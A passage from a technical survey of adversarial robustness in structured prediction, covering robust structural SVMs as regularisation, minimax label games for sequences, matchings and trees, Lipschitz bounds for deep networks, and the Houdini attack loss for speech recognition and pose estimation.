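No term contains both δ and ỹ, so the maximum splits into two:

max over δ of w·δ + max over ỹ of [ w·φ(x, ỹ) − w·φ(x, y) + Δ(y, ỹ) ].

The second part is the ordinary structural SVM's shortfall. For the first part, let ν = Mδ. Then δ = M⁻¹ν, and the limit on the adversary becomes ‖ν‖ ≤ 1:

max over ‖Mδ‖ ≤ 1 of w·δ = max over ‖ν‖ ≤ 1 of w·(M⁻¹ν) = max over ‖ν‖ ≤ 1 of (M⁻¹w)·ν = ‖M⁻¹w‖∗.

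The middle step moves M⁻¹ from ν to w, which is allowed because M is symmetric. The last step is the definition of the dual norm ‖·‖∗: the largest product a vector can have with any vector of norm at most 1. The robust problem is therefore

minimise f(w) + ‖M⁻¹w‖∗ + ξ, subject to ξ ≥ max over ỹ of [ w·φ(x, ỹ) − w·φ(x, y) + Δ(y, ỹ) ].

The robust problem is an ordinary structural SVM with one more penalty on the weights. The same cutting-plane algorithm solves it, and finding the output that most violates the margin constraint is no harder than before.

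The shape of the penalty depends on how the budget limits the adversary. The table compares two pairs of weights under three kinds of budget, each of size 2.

| Limit on the changes | Penalty | Weights (3, 1) | Weights (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: absolute changes add up to at most 2 | 2 × largest absolute weight | 6 | 4 |
| L2: the vector of changes has length at most 2 | 2 × length of the weight vector | 6.3 | 5.7 |
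| L∞: each feature changes by at most 2 | 2 × sum of the absolute weights | 8 | 8 |

Under the L1 budget, the adversary uses its whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. If both pairs of weights fit the data equally well, the learner chooses (2, 2), which spreads the weight over both features. Under the L∞ budget, the adversary can change every feature at once, so spreading the weight does not reduce the damage. The resulting penalty is the one used in the Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) interprets the Lasso as protection against worst-case changes to the data.

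The L2 case covers the ordinary structural SVM. If the adversary may make any feature change of length up to r, the penalty is r‖w‖. The usual penalty is squared, but Xu and colleagues point out that the two forms are equivalent once the constant is adjusted. The radius can be computed after training, because weights w that minimise ½‖w‖² + C·ξ also minimise r‖w‖ + ξ with r = ‖w‖/C. If C is 10 and the trained weights have length 5, the model is optimal against feature changes of length up to 0.5. An ordinary structural SVM is therefore already robust to changes within this radius, although its designer probably chose C for accuracy without considering an adversary.

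Torkamani and Lowd also treated polyhedral sets, in which the adversary's δ must satisfy linear constraints Aδ ≤ b. By linear programming duality, the most the adversary can gain, max w·δ, equals the minimum of b·λ subject to Aᵀλ = w and λ ≥ 0. The learner therefore replaces w with Aᵀλ, learns λ directly and adds the linear penalty b·λ to its objective. If both kinds of constraint apply, the penalty is ‖M⁻¹(w − Aᵀλ)‖∗ + b·λ, and the learner optimizes w and λ together.

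### Turning a budget of edits into a penalty

A website's owner may be able to estimate how many words or links a spammer can change, but can hardly estimate the size of δ. Torkamani and Lowd derived a conversion between the two for what they called multinomial features, which are sums of products of input variables and labels, all with values between 0 and 1. Examples are the number of pages with label k that contain word j, and the number of links between two pages that both have label k. Because these features can count links, the penalty can cover link edits as well as word edits.

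Suppose the adversary can make B edits, and each input variable contributes to at most d features. The total change in the features is then at most B·d, and the penalty is B·d times the largest absolute weight. With two labels, each word contributes to two features, so a budget of B_w word edits allows a total change of 2B_w. The same calculation gives 2B_e for links. Torkamani and Lowd merged the two limits into one:

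Σ |δ_word| / 4B_w + Σ |δ_link| / 4B_e ≤ 1.

The penalty is then the larger of 4B_w times the largest word weight and 4B_e times the largest link weight. This is larger than necessary, because an adversary that leaves the links unchanged can now change the word features by 4B_w. If the two limits stay separate, the penalty is 2B_w times the largest word weight plus 2B_e times the largest link weight, which is never larger than the first penalty and can be half as large.

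### Political blogs from 2003 to 2013

Torkamani and Lowd tested the method on the same collection of political blogs as before, but with new text. For each year from 2003 to 2013, they took the Internet Archive's snapshot of each blog closest to October 10 and dropped blogs that were inactive around that date. The models labelled each blog using 250 informative words and its links to other blogs.

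They divided the blogs into three separate networks and rotated their roles, training each model on one network, tuning it on the second and testing it on the third. They used only the 2004 snapshots for training and tuning, but tested on all 11 years. For the standard structural SVM, they tuned only the strength of its ordinary penalty. For the robust model, they also tuned the strength of the new L∞ penalty. The candidate values included zero, so tuning could switch off either penalty.

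The two models had very similar error rates on the 2004 snapshot. Both did worse on earlier and later snapshots, but the robust model's error was often substantially lower. Torkamani and Lowd attributed this to the limit on the largest weights, which keeps the model from relying on a political buzzword that may fall out of use.

This is evidence of resistance to drift, the gradual change of data over time. Like the test with random edits to linked pages, it is only weak evidence of robustness to attack, because the bloggers changed their vocabulary for their own reasons, whereas an adversary who knew the weights would have picked the most damaging words. Torkamani and Lowd set B_w equal to B_e and chose the value that worked best on unaltered 2004 blogs, so the budget didn't describe a real opponent either. They also didn't try a second penalty of another shape, so the L∞ form may matter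 less than having more regularisation of any kind.

### How loose the bound can be

Torkamani's dissertation abstract describes robustness to manipulated data as equivalent to regularisation. The equivalence is exact when the adversary chooses the change δ independently of the wrong output, but for altered inputs the penalty gives only an upper bound.

An appendix to the dissertation makes the difference visible. For each feature, δ is a sum of terms of the form

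(change in the input product) × (label product under ỹ − label product under y).

If the rival output gives a page its correct label, the second factor is zero for that page's words, and editing them does not affect the comparison. The simplified adversary ignores this, so it can gain the full w·δ even when it chooses the correct output as the rival, although no edit can make an output score higher than itself.

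Suppose the correct label for a single spam page leads by 10 points, the required margin is 1, and the adversary can reduce the lead by at most 4. The lead is still 6 after the worst attack, so the real loss is 0, but the penalty is 4. In general, the real worst-case loss is at least the ordinary loss, which the adversary gets by doing nothing, and at most the ordinary loss plus the penalty. This upper bound is exact when the adversary can actually make the most damaging feature change against the worst rival output. It is loosest for models that already separate correct outputs from wrong ones by a large margin. For those models, the penalty may shrink useful weights to prevent attacks that would have failed anyway.

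The conversion from edits to feature changes requires multinomial features, such as word counts and link counts. A word's share of a page's total length isn't multinomial, because deleting one word changes the shares of all the others. Distances between pages and features learned by a neural network aren't multinomial either. The main theorem still applies to such features if someone can supply a valid set of changes δ, but the conversion can't produce one. Under an L2 budget, the penalty also grows with the number of pages in the network. For a word count summed over 1,000 pages, the conversion multiplies the input budget by at least √1,000, or about 32.

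### Regression, kernels and deep networks

More recent results in regression show what it takes for the equivalence to be exact. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, considered an adversary who shifts the inputs by a root-mean-square distance of at most r. For a linear model with weights β, the worst-case mean squared error is exactly

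(√(mean squared error) + r‖β‖∗)².

If each example has its own budget r instead, the worst case is the average of (|error| + r‖β‖∗)² over the examples. Stefansson and colleagues proved a formula that covers these two cases and those between them. They also showed that r can be set without knowing the noise level, which is usually needed to set an ordinary penalty. According to *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014), however, even in linear regression the penalty is generally only an upper bound on the worst case when one norm measures the errors and another limits the changes in the data.

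Like Torkamani and Lowd, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) moved from altered inputs to altered features. Their paper, *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, does this for kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. The worst change of length up to r in feature space increases an error of size |e| to |e| + r‖f‖, where f is the learned function. This bounds the damage from a corresponding set of input changes. For a Gaussian kernel with its width parameter at 1, a feature budget of r = 1 covers every input change of length up to about 0.83. Even with the budget left at a default value, the method often performed about as well as standard kernel regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

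Deep networks break the argument at its first step. In a linear model, a change δ moves the score by w·δ whatever the original input was. In a deep network the effect depends on the input, so the usual substitute is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input anywhere. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this to models that reconstruct signals from indirect measurements. With a budget ε on the mean squared shift in the data, the worst-case error is at most

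(√(mean squared error) + √(ε(1 + L²)))².

The formula resembles the one for linear regression, with L in place of the weight norm. It is only an upper bound, because the sensitivity in the region the adversary can reach from the actual data may be far below L.

Computing L is NP-hard, so Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, penalised an upper bound on it, even though their networks had only one hidden layer. They also noted that such a network's weights can be rescaled without changing its predictions. If a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, changing them to 0.1 and 10 leaves the function the same but raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to about 100. The size of the weights therefore no longer determines how robust the network is.

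Multiplying the norms of the layers avoids this problem and gives another upper bound on L. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this bound in its analysis. The bound can be far larger than L. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so L is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. With ten such pairs, L is still 1, but the product is more than a million.

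With normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals to a standard size, the product of the weight norms can also be far smaller than L. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that L can then grow exponentially with depth even if every layer's weight matrix has norm 1. Their construction uses two almost identical batches of inputs. The examples in one batch are linearly dependent, while the other batch has a tiny component in a new direction, which repeated normalisation enlarges. The theorem concerns specially chosen weights, but experiments on three image datasets showed a similar effect. Noise that added new directions to an image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise confined to the image's existing directions.

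Limiting a network's sensitivity can still help in practice. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two small image classifiers that had similar accuracy on clean images, one with an enforced limit on L and the other with an ordinary weight penalty. As the attack grew stronger, the accuracy of the network with the limit fell more gradually. The networks also used different training algorithms, so the limit may not account for the whole difference.

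## Tags, matchings and trees: learning against worst-case labels

The adversaries described so far change words, links or feature counts while the correct labels stay fixed. In the games developed by Ziebart's group at Illinois, the adversary instead chooses the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. A training set usually contains only one labelling of each input, and many distributions of labels would match it on overall statistics, such as how often a noun follows "the". The learner minimizes its expected loss under whichever of these distributions makes that loss largest.

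### The game and its potentials

For each input x, the predictor chooses a probability P̂(ŷ | x) for every possible output, and the adversary chooses a probability P̌(y̌ | x) for every possible labelling. The predictor wants a low expected task loss between the two, and the adversary wants a high one:

min over P̂ max over P̌ of E[loss(ŷ, y̌)], subject to E[φ(x, y̌)] = the average of φ(x, y) in the training data.

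The constraint applies only to the adversary. Without it, the adversary would pick labels at random and the predictor could only guess. If one feature counts the nouns that follow "the", the adversary's labellings must contain as many of these nouns on average as the training labels do, but the adversary can choose which sentences they occur in. Each additional feature further limits the labellings the adversary can choose.

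Lagrange multipliers move the constraint into the payoff. Each feature gets a weight θⱼ, and ψ(y̌) = θ·φ(x, y̌) is the potential of a labelling, the same linear score that structural SVMs and CRFs use. The learner now solves

min over θ of the training average of { max over P̌ min over P̂ of E[loss(ŷ, y̌) + ψ(y̌)] − ψ(y) }.

With θ fixed, each training example has a separate game. The problem is convex because, for each P̌, the expression in braces is a constant plus a linear function of θ, and a maximum of such functions is convex. The gradient of the objective is the adversary's expected features minus the training features, so training adjusts each weight until the two match.

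Minimising Hamming loss directly is NP-hard in general (Li, Asif and colleagues, *Adversarial Sequence Tagging*, 2016), so structural SVMs and CRFs replace the task loss with a surrogate and fit it to the exact training data. The adversarial game instead uses the exact loss, with a pessimistic approximation of the training labels.

### From one label to a sequence

Take a single label that is 0 or 1, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction. Let the potential be 0.4 for label 1 and 0 for label 0. The payoffs, which the predictor wants to keep low, are:

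| | Adversary: 0 | Adversary: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor: 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Predictor: 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the predictor chooses 1 with probability p, its expected penalty is p when the adversary chooses 0 and 1.4 − p when the adversary chooses 1. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.7, where both equal the value of the game, 0.7. The adversary's best strategy is to choose each label half the time. To get the training loss, we subtract the potential of the correct label from the game's value, which gives 0.3 if that label is 1 and 0.7 if it is 0.

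Now suppose that 70% of the training labels are 1 and that this share is the only statistic. For a potential ψ between −1 and 1, the average training loss is

0.7 · (1 − ψ)/2 + 0.3 · (1 + ψ)/2 = 0.5 − 0.2ψ.

It falls to 0.3 at ψ = 1 and rises for larger ψ. At ψ = 1 the predictor always outputs 1 and is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest error rate possible without further information.

An ordinary SVM would also get this case right. But according to Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, two of the three main ways to extend the SVM to three or more labels are not Fisher consistent, and the third often predicts poorly when there are few features.

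A sequence of two tags already needs a table with four rows and four columns. Suppose the potential is 0.8 for the sequence 11 and 0 for the others:

| | Adversary: 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor: 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Three binary tags need an 8 by 8 table, and 20 words with 45 possible tags each need about 10³³ rows and as many columns. The double oracle method, a form of constraint generation, solves the game without writing out the full table. It starts with one or a few sequences for each player and solves that small game. It then finds each player's best reply to the other's current strategy, adds these replies to the game, and solves it again. It repeats this until neither player has a reply that improves its result.

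If both players start with 11 in the two-tag game, the adversary's best reply is 00, which gives it 2, and the predictor's best reply to 00 is also 00. In the resulting two-by-two game, the predictor chooses 11 with probability 0.7, the adversary chooses each sequence half the time, and the value is 1.4. Switching to 01 or 10 would give the adversary only 1, while its current mixture gives it 1.4 whichever of the four sequences the predictor chooses. Neither player can improve, so the method has solved the full game using half of the rows and columns.

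Finding a best reply is much easier than solving the game. The adversary's best reply is the sequence with the highest sum of potential and expected loss, which dynamic programming can find on a chain. Under Hamming loss, the predictor's best reply is the adversary's most probable tag at each position. No one has proved a polynomial bound on the number of rounds, although the experiments took few.

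Marginal probabilities avoid this uncertainty. Hamming loss is a sum over positions, so the only part of the predictor's distribution that affects the expected loss is the probability of each tag at each position. For 20 words and 45 tags, that is 900 numbers. The adversary's distribution also requires the probability of each pair of neighbouring tags, because the potentials depend on pairs. With 19 pairs of positions, that adds 38,475 numbers. Li, Asif and colleagues used marginals for the predictor only, which saved time on long sequences but not on those shorter than about 20. *Distributionally Robust Graphical Models* (Fathony, Rezaei and colleagues, 2018) used them for both players and obtained a polynomial-time learning algorithm for chains and trees.

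### Matchings: consistency and cost

Bipartite matching, the one-to-one pairing of objects from two sets such as successive video frames, separates the three methods clearly. Fathony, Behpour and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Consistent Adversarial Bipartite Matching*, made the following comparison:

| | Fisher consistent | Task loss in training | Cost for matchings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | yes | absent | #P-hard |
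| Structural SVM | no | inside an upper bound | one fast search per example and step |
| Adversarial game | yes | exact, against worst-case labels | repeated searches or projections |

For matchings, the CRF's sum Z(x) is the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like a determinant but without the minus signs. Computing a permanent is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A program can list all 120 matchings for five objects, but 20 objects have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to list, and sampling them takes too long to be practical.

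The structural SVM needs only the best matching, which the Hungarian algorithm finds in time proportional to n³. It is weak when no matching has a majority. Suppose the correct matching of three objects is 123 with probability 0.4, 231 with probability 0.3 and 312 with probability 0.3. No two of these share a pair. Predicting 123 is best, with an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

If the SVM gives each pair in 123 a score of 1, its training loss is 0 when 123 is correct and 6 otherwise, which averages 3.6. If it gives every pair a score of 0, the loss is 3. Training therefore favors scores that don't distinguish between the matchings, even with unlimited data.

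If every pair outside 123 has a potential of −1 and the predictor chooses 123, each wrong pair adds 1 to the loss and subtracts 1 through its potential, so the adversary gets 0 whatever it does. Subtracting the average potential of the correct matching, −1.8, gives a training loss of at most 1.8. No other potentials can make this loss lower, because the adversary can always copy the true distribution. The potentials then cancel, leaving the lowest possible expected loss, also 1.8. Fathony, Behpour and colleagues proved in general that minimising this training loss gives the best prediction, provided that one matching is strictly best.

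By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, a table of pair probabilities comes from some mixture of matchings exactly when its entries are non-negative and every row and column adds up to 1. The algorithm therefore works with tables instead of listing matchings. For 30 objects, each table has 900 entries, while there are about 2.7 × 10³² matchings. If P and Q are the two players' tables for n objects, the expected Hamming loss is n − Σ PᵢⱼQᵢⱼ. The algorithm adds a small quadratic term to make the problem smooth, and it repeatedly projects tables onto the permitted set by correcting the rows and columns in turn.

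They tested the method on pedestrian tracking, training on one video dataset and testing on another. Each frame had 12 to 34 elements, including dummy ones for people who enter or leave. On all six pairs of datasets from the larger collection, the marginal version matched more elements correctly than the structural SVM. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, with the largest from 73.1% to 76.3%, and all were statistically significant. On the two smaller pairs, the methods performed about equally.

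Training on 50 examples took 2 to 10 seconds for the game and at most a third of a second for the SVM, though the SVM ran in C++ and the game in MATLAB. The double oracle version needed only 6 to 14 matchings on average, but took much longer to train than the marginal version.

Fathony, Behpour and colleagues credit Fisher consistency for the gain. But the theorem assumes unrestricted potentials and the true distribution, while the tracker used a linear combination of image features and a limited number of frames. Consistency makes the result less surprising but can't explain it by itself.

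CRFs are consistent too, but only if the final prediction takes the loss into account. Suppose a CRF assigns probability 0.4 to the tag sequence 00, 0.3 to 10 and 0.3 to 11. The most probable sequence is 00, with an expected Hamming loss of 0.9. But the first tag is 1 with probability 0.6 and the second is 0 with probability 0.7, so 10 has a lower expected loss of 0.7.

The CRF is another version of the same game. Fathony, Rezaei and colleagues explain that if we replace the task loss with −log P̂(y̌), both players' best strategy is the CRF's distribution. A CRF is therefore robust to worst-case labels when we measure success by logarithmic loss. When data is limited, it may use that data to estimate probabilities that don't affect any decision.

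### Results on sequences

Li, Asif and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of sequence: the movements of 30 volunteers wearing smartphones at their waists, the group activities of a troop of 26 baboons wearing sensor collars, and the text of 48 internet FAQ documents, with each line labeled as head, question, answer or tail. The table gives the share of correct labels. Each baboon row names the day used for training, and the other day was used for testing.

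| Data | CRF | Structural SVM | Adversarial game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 97.12% | 97.03% | 97.19% |
| Baboons, day 1 | 75.63% | 75.63% | 77.30% |
| Baboons, day 2 | 68.66% | 63.65% | 69.22% |
| FAQ lines | 87.62% | 94.23% | 94.42% |

The game came first every time, but often by very little. Its largest lead over the better rival, on the first baboon dataset, was 12 labels out of 718, and the paper reports no significance tests. The FAQ results show that a surrogate loss can be a poor guide to the task loss. On the test documents, the game did more than 12 times worse than the SVM on the loss the SVM was trained to minimize (35,291 against 2,816), yet it labelled slightly more lines correctly.

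The reported prediction times are less informative about the methods. On human activity, the CRF took 1,050 seconds, the game 193 and the SVM 0.04. Li, Asif and colleagues attribute the CRF's time to its sum over sequences, but on a chain this sum takes about as much computation as the search for the best sequence. Most of the 26,000-fold gap between the CRF and the SVM must therefore come from the software.

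Some task losses don't add up over positions. The F-score, common for finding names in text, is

F = 2 × (names correctly found) / (names predicted + names present),

where, to keep the arithmetic simple, each word tagged as a name counts as one. The benefit of one more correct tag depends on how many others there are. Wang, Rezaei and Ziebart (2017), in *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures*, put this score directly into the game. To find the adversary's best reply, their algorithm fixes the number of name tags in the adversary's sequence. The score then splits into one term per position, and dynamic programming can find the best sequence with that number. The algorithm repeats this for every possible number and keeps the best result.

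They trained on the first 300, 1,000 or 3,000 sentences of a standard news collection and compared the game with a CRF that used the same features. With 300 sentences, the game raised the F-score on the second test set from the CRF's 40.0 to 44.7 for people and from 52.1 to 66.3 for places. With 3,000, it raised the score from 81.1 to 84.9 for people but lowered it from 82.8 to 80.8 for places. Training against worst-case labels seems to help most when there are few training sentences, although each test set was only as large as the training set.

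Their experiment on word alignment, which links each word of a sentence to its translation, is harder to interpret. It measured alignment error rate, which is related to the F-score but also allows for optional links. Even for a five-word English sentence and an eight-word French one, the full payoff table has about 1.3 × 10³¹ entries.

After training on 100 sentence pairs, the game had an error rate of 7.3% on 347 test pairs, compared with 13.3% for a structural SVM. But the SVM had to match words one to one, while this version of the game did not. With the one-to-one rule, the game's error rate was 14.5%, so much of the improvement may come from dropping the rule. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the SVM and its features because the originals weren't available.

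### Cuts and other networks of labels

*ARC* (Behpour, Xing and Ziebart, 2018) builds an adversarial game on the two-label associative networks that Torkamani and Lowd used for linked web pages. The adversary finds its best reply by computing a minimum cut in a graph where the weight of each edge to a label node combines the potential with the predictor's expected error. The predictor again chooses the more probable label for each object.

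They first tested the method on four datasets in which similar examples tend to have the same label, and linked the examples by similarity. All figures in the table are for test data. The error is the share of labels that are wrong. The hinge loss, which the SVM uses as a surrogate for the error, is supposed to be an upper bound on it.

| Data | SVM hinge loss | SVM error | Game value | Game error |
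|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.22 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Breast cancer | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gisette (handwritten digits) | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Spect (heart scans) | 1.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Random guessing gives an error of 0.5 and the error can't exceed 1, so a hinge loss of 1.22 guarantees nothing about the error. The value of the constrained game is an average of losses between 0 and 1, so it always stays in that range. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because the test sets had 80 to 200 examples and the difference on the heart scans is two or three cases.

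On nine more datasets, where each item can have several labels, the game had an average error of 0.113. The best of three other methods averaged 0.127, but none of the three was a structural SVM. Solving a game took 7 to 21 minimum cuts on average, while an SVM prediction takes one.

Fathony, Rezaei and colleagues extended the approach to any loss that adds up over labels, on networks that are trees or nearly trees. In one test, the model classified the intensity of an emotion in each frame of a face sequence as neutral, increasing or apex. They used 167 sequences from 100 people, split them at random 20 times, and scored the predictions with six loss measures, three of which gave later frames more weight.

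The game had an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.35 for both the CRF and the structural SVM. The CRF did best on unweighted errors, with a loss of 0.32 against the game's 0.34. When errors on later frames had more weight, the game had a loss of 0.28 and the CRF 0.32. These weights don't change a CRF's predictions, because its training doesn't use the loss and the best label for a frame is the same however much that frame counts.

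A second task was to decide which phrase in a sentence plays which role for a verb. The game and the SVM both had a loss of 0.14, and the CRF had 0.19. The game's advantage over the CRF here comes from training on the task loss, which the SVM also does.

### Trees, and errors in the training statistics

In all these games the adversary has to match the training averages exactly. If the training averages differ from the true ones, the true distribution of labels isn't among the adversary's options, and the game's value no longer bounds the expected loss. With few examples or many features, some averages will be well off. Li, Saeed and colleagues, in *Moment Distributionally Robust Tree Structured Prediction* (2022), therefore let the adversary miss them by a total of up to ε:

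‖E[φ(x, y̌)] − the training average of φ(x, y)‖ ≤ ε.

This freedom lets the adversary shift the expected features by any vector of length up to ε. As in Torkamani and Lowd's derivation, this adds a penalty on the weights to the training problem. The penalty here is ε‖θ‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is again the dual norm, and this time the equivalence is exact. Earlier games in this line of work also needed a penalty, but their designers added it by hand.

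The allowance can prevent the learner from identifying the more common label. In the one-label example, where 70% of the labels are 1, an adversary with ε = 0.2 can lower the share to 50%. The average training loss for potentials from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5 − 0.2ψ + 0.2ψ = 0.5, so minimizing it does not favor label 1, however much data the learner has. Li, Saeed and colleagues show that the method is Fisher consistent when ε = 0 but not when ε is fixed at a positive value. It becomes consistent again if ε shrinks in proportion to m^(−α), where m is the number of examples and α is between 0 and ½.

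They also bounded how much worse the learned model's worst-case loss can be than that of the best model of the same form. If the loss never exceeds K and no feature vector is longer than B, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the excess is at most

(4KB / (ε√m)) · (1 + (3/2)·√(ln(4/ρ)/2)).

With ε fixed, 100 times as many examples make the bound ten times smaller. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√m, the bound grows, so α must stay below ½.

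Li, Saeed and colleagues applied their method to dependency parsing, which connects each word to the word it depends on, forming a tree. A 20-word sentence has about 10²⁵ possible trees. Best replies are still easy to compute, because fast algorithms find the tree with the highest total score. The marginal version needs only the probability of each connection, but it must project these probabilities onto the set that mixtures of trees can produce. This set is harder to describe than its counterpart for matchings, so they developed a new algorithm that splits the projection into simpler ones and repeatedly reconciles their results.

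They compared the game with BiAF, a leading neural parser, by training only the last layer of each on 10 to 1,000 sentences. The table gives the percentage of words that the marginal version of the game attached to the correct word, averaged over five random samples.

| Treebank | BiAF, 10 sentences | Game, 10 sentences | BiAF, 1,000 sentences | Game, 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.48 | 94.51 | 97.16 | 97.12 |
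| Chinese | 88.45 | 89.19 | 91.70 | 91.67 |
| Dutch | 90.86 | 92.41 | 94.98 | 95.15 |
| Turkish | 17.64 | 24.85 | 42.82 | 43.18 |

The game helped with 10 sentences and made little difference with 1,000. Scores above 90% after 10 sentences were possible only because the features for English, Chinese and Dutch came from a network trained on the whole treebank. The Turkish results better reflect real data scarcity because the features, too, came only from the sampled sentences.

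The marginal version took 0.28 seconds per training step, about as long as BiAF's 0.34, but had to process the whole training set at each step. The double oracle version took 7.25 seconds per step and attached only 36.3% of words correctly on 1,000 Turkish sentences.

Part of the advantage may come from a weakness in the baseline. BiAF's training treats the choice of each word's parent as a separate problem. *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction* (2023) proves that such a word-by-word loss is not consistent for trees, so minimising it may not lead to the most probable tree even with the true distribution. The likelihood of the whole tree doesn't have this defect, and computing it takes time proportional to the cube of the sentence length. A parser trained on that likelihood would be a stronger baseline and would show how much of the gain comes from the adversary.

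### Protection against altered inputs

The adversary never changes the input x, so the game does not prepare the model for a page from which a spammer has deleted a word. Li, Asif and colleagues distinguish their work from spam filtering on this ground, and Behpour and colleagues call their adversary "less powerful" than one that manipulates data. Fathony, Rezaei and colleagues state that they impose no robustness to the inputs.

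The two linked pages from the start show the problem. If the scores in that example are used as potentials, the game's predictor labels both pages spam with certainty before the attack. After the spammer deletes one word from page A, "both non-spam" has the highest potential, and the predictor gives "non-spam" an average probability of 75% per page. The predictor is less confident than before, which might help someone who checks doubtful cases by hand, but it now prefers the wrong label for both pages.

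The group answers that labels are uncertain whether or not anyone attacks, because every learner has limited data and annotators make mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) makes the opposite criticism of the usual adversarial training, that it considers changes to the inputs but overlooks errors in the labels. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies the usual attacks, which change only the inputs. Robustness to these attacks does not imply robustness to label errors, nor does robustness to label errors imply robustness to these attacks.

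The version with an allowance for error also covers some deliberate attacks on the training data. Suppose someone changes the labels of a share η of the training examples, and no feature vector is longer than B. Each changed example moves its features by at most 2B, so the averages move by at most 2ηB. With ε = 2ηB, the clean labels remain among the adversary's options, and the game's value still bounds the loss on them. Examples whose inputs are also fake need other guarantees. *Distributionally Robust Structure Learning for Discrete Pairwise Markov Networks*, by Li, Shi and colleagues in the same group, uses distributional robustness to learn which labels are linked when the data are noisy or scarce.

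The penalty also gives some protection at test time. Suppose an altered input changes the feature difference φ(x, y̌) − φ(x, y) by a vector of length at most ε, whichever labelling the adversary picks. The game's training loss on that input can then rise by at most ε‖θ‖∗, the term that Li, Saeed and colleagues add, so their objective is also an upper bound on the worst-case training loss under such changes. Like Torkamani and Lowd's bound, it may be loose, and using it requires converting a budget of edits into a value of ε. Li, Saeed and colleagues chose ε for accuracy on unaltered sentences and ran no attacks.

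Other researchers have modelled uncertainty about inputs and labels together. The 2025 regression paper proposes an uncertainty set in which both can change. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) separates the two uncertainties and measures the one about labels by how much annotators disagree, so its size needs no tuning. The baboon data would have suited this approach because four experts labelled the troop's activities, but Li, Asif and colleagues kept only the majority vote.

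*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) presents a related method for disturbed inputs. It applies to models that predict costs, such as travel times, which an optimiser then uses to make a decision, such as choosing a route. The surrogate loss is convex in the predictions and, under certain assumptions, Fisher consistent with high probability. The method treats input disturbances as shifts in the predicted costs, which the paper acknowledges is questionable for arbitrary kinds of model.

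## Houdini: attacking speech recognition and pose estimation through the task's own error measure

The adversarial games use the exact task loss in training because surrogate losses match it only loosely. Attacks on trained models have the same problem. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the training loss, but raising that loss doesn't always cause more errors in the output. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) built the task loss into the attack and tested it on speech recognition, pose estimation and image segmentation.

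### Error measures without a useful gradient

The usual task loss for speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / (words in the correct transcript).

Word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words. Pose estimation locates a person's joints in an image. Its usual measure is the share of joints that the model places within half a head's size of the correct position. Like Hamming loss, both measures change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient.

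Many speech recognisers are trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss instead. For each short frame of audio, the network outputs a probability for every character and for a blank. Many sequences of these characters and blanks produce the same text after merging repeats and then dropping blanks. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that produce the correct transcript. Pose networks typically output a heatmap for each joint, and the heatmap's highest point is the joint's predicted position. Training often minimises the mean squared error (MSE) over all the heatmap's pixels.

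An attacker can raise either loss without causing any new errors. The CTC loss keeps growing as an already wrong transcript moves further from the correct one. The squared error grows when a heatmap's background brightens, even if the peak doesn't move.

### The Houdini loss

Let g(x, y) be the network's score for the true output y, and g(x, ŷ) its score for the predicted output ŷ. The Houdini loss is

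H = P(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, y),

where γ is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ℓ is the task loss. The probability is one half when the two scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as the wrong output pulls ahead. H therefore never exceeds the task loss, and gets close to it when the model is confidently wrong.

The product is differentiable because the Gaussian probability is a smooth function of the scores, while ℓ is a constant for any two given outputs. Write d for the gap g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

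∇ₓH = (1/√(2π)) · exp(−d²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · (∇ₓg(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓg(x, y)).

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, computes the last factor. If the model's prediction is correct, ŷ equals y, so ℓ and the gradient are both zero. The attacker then has to choose a wrong output as ŷ, such as the one with the second-highest score.

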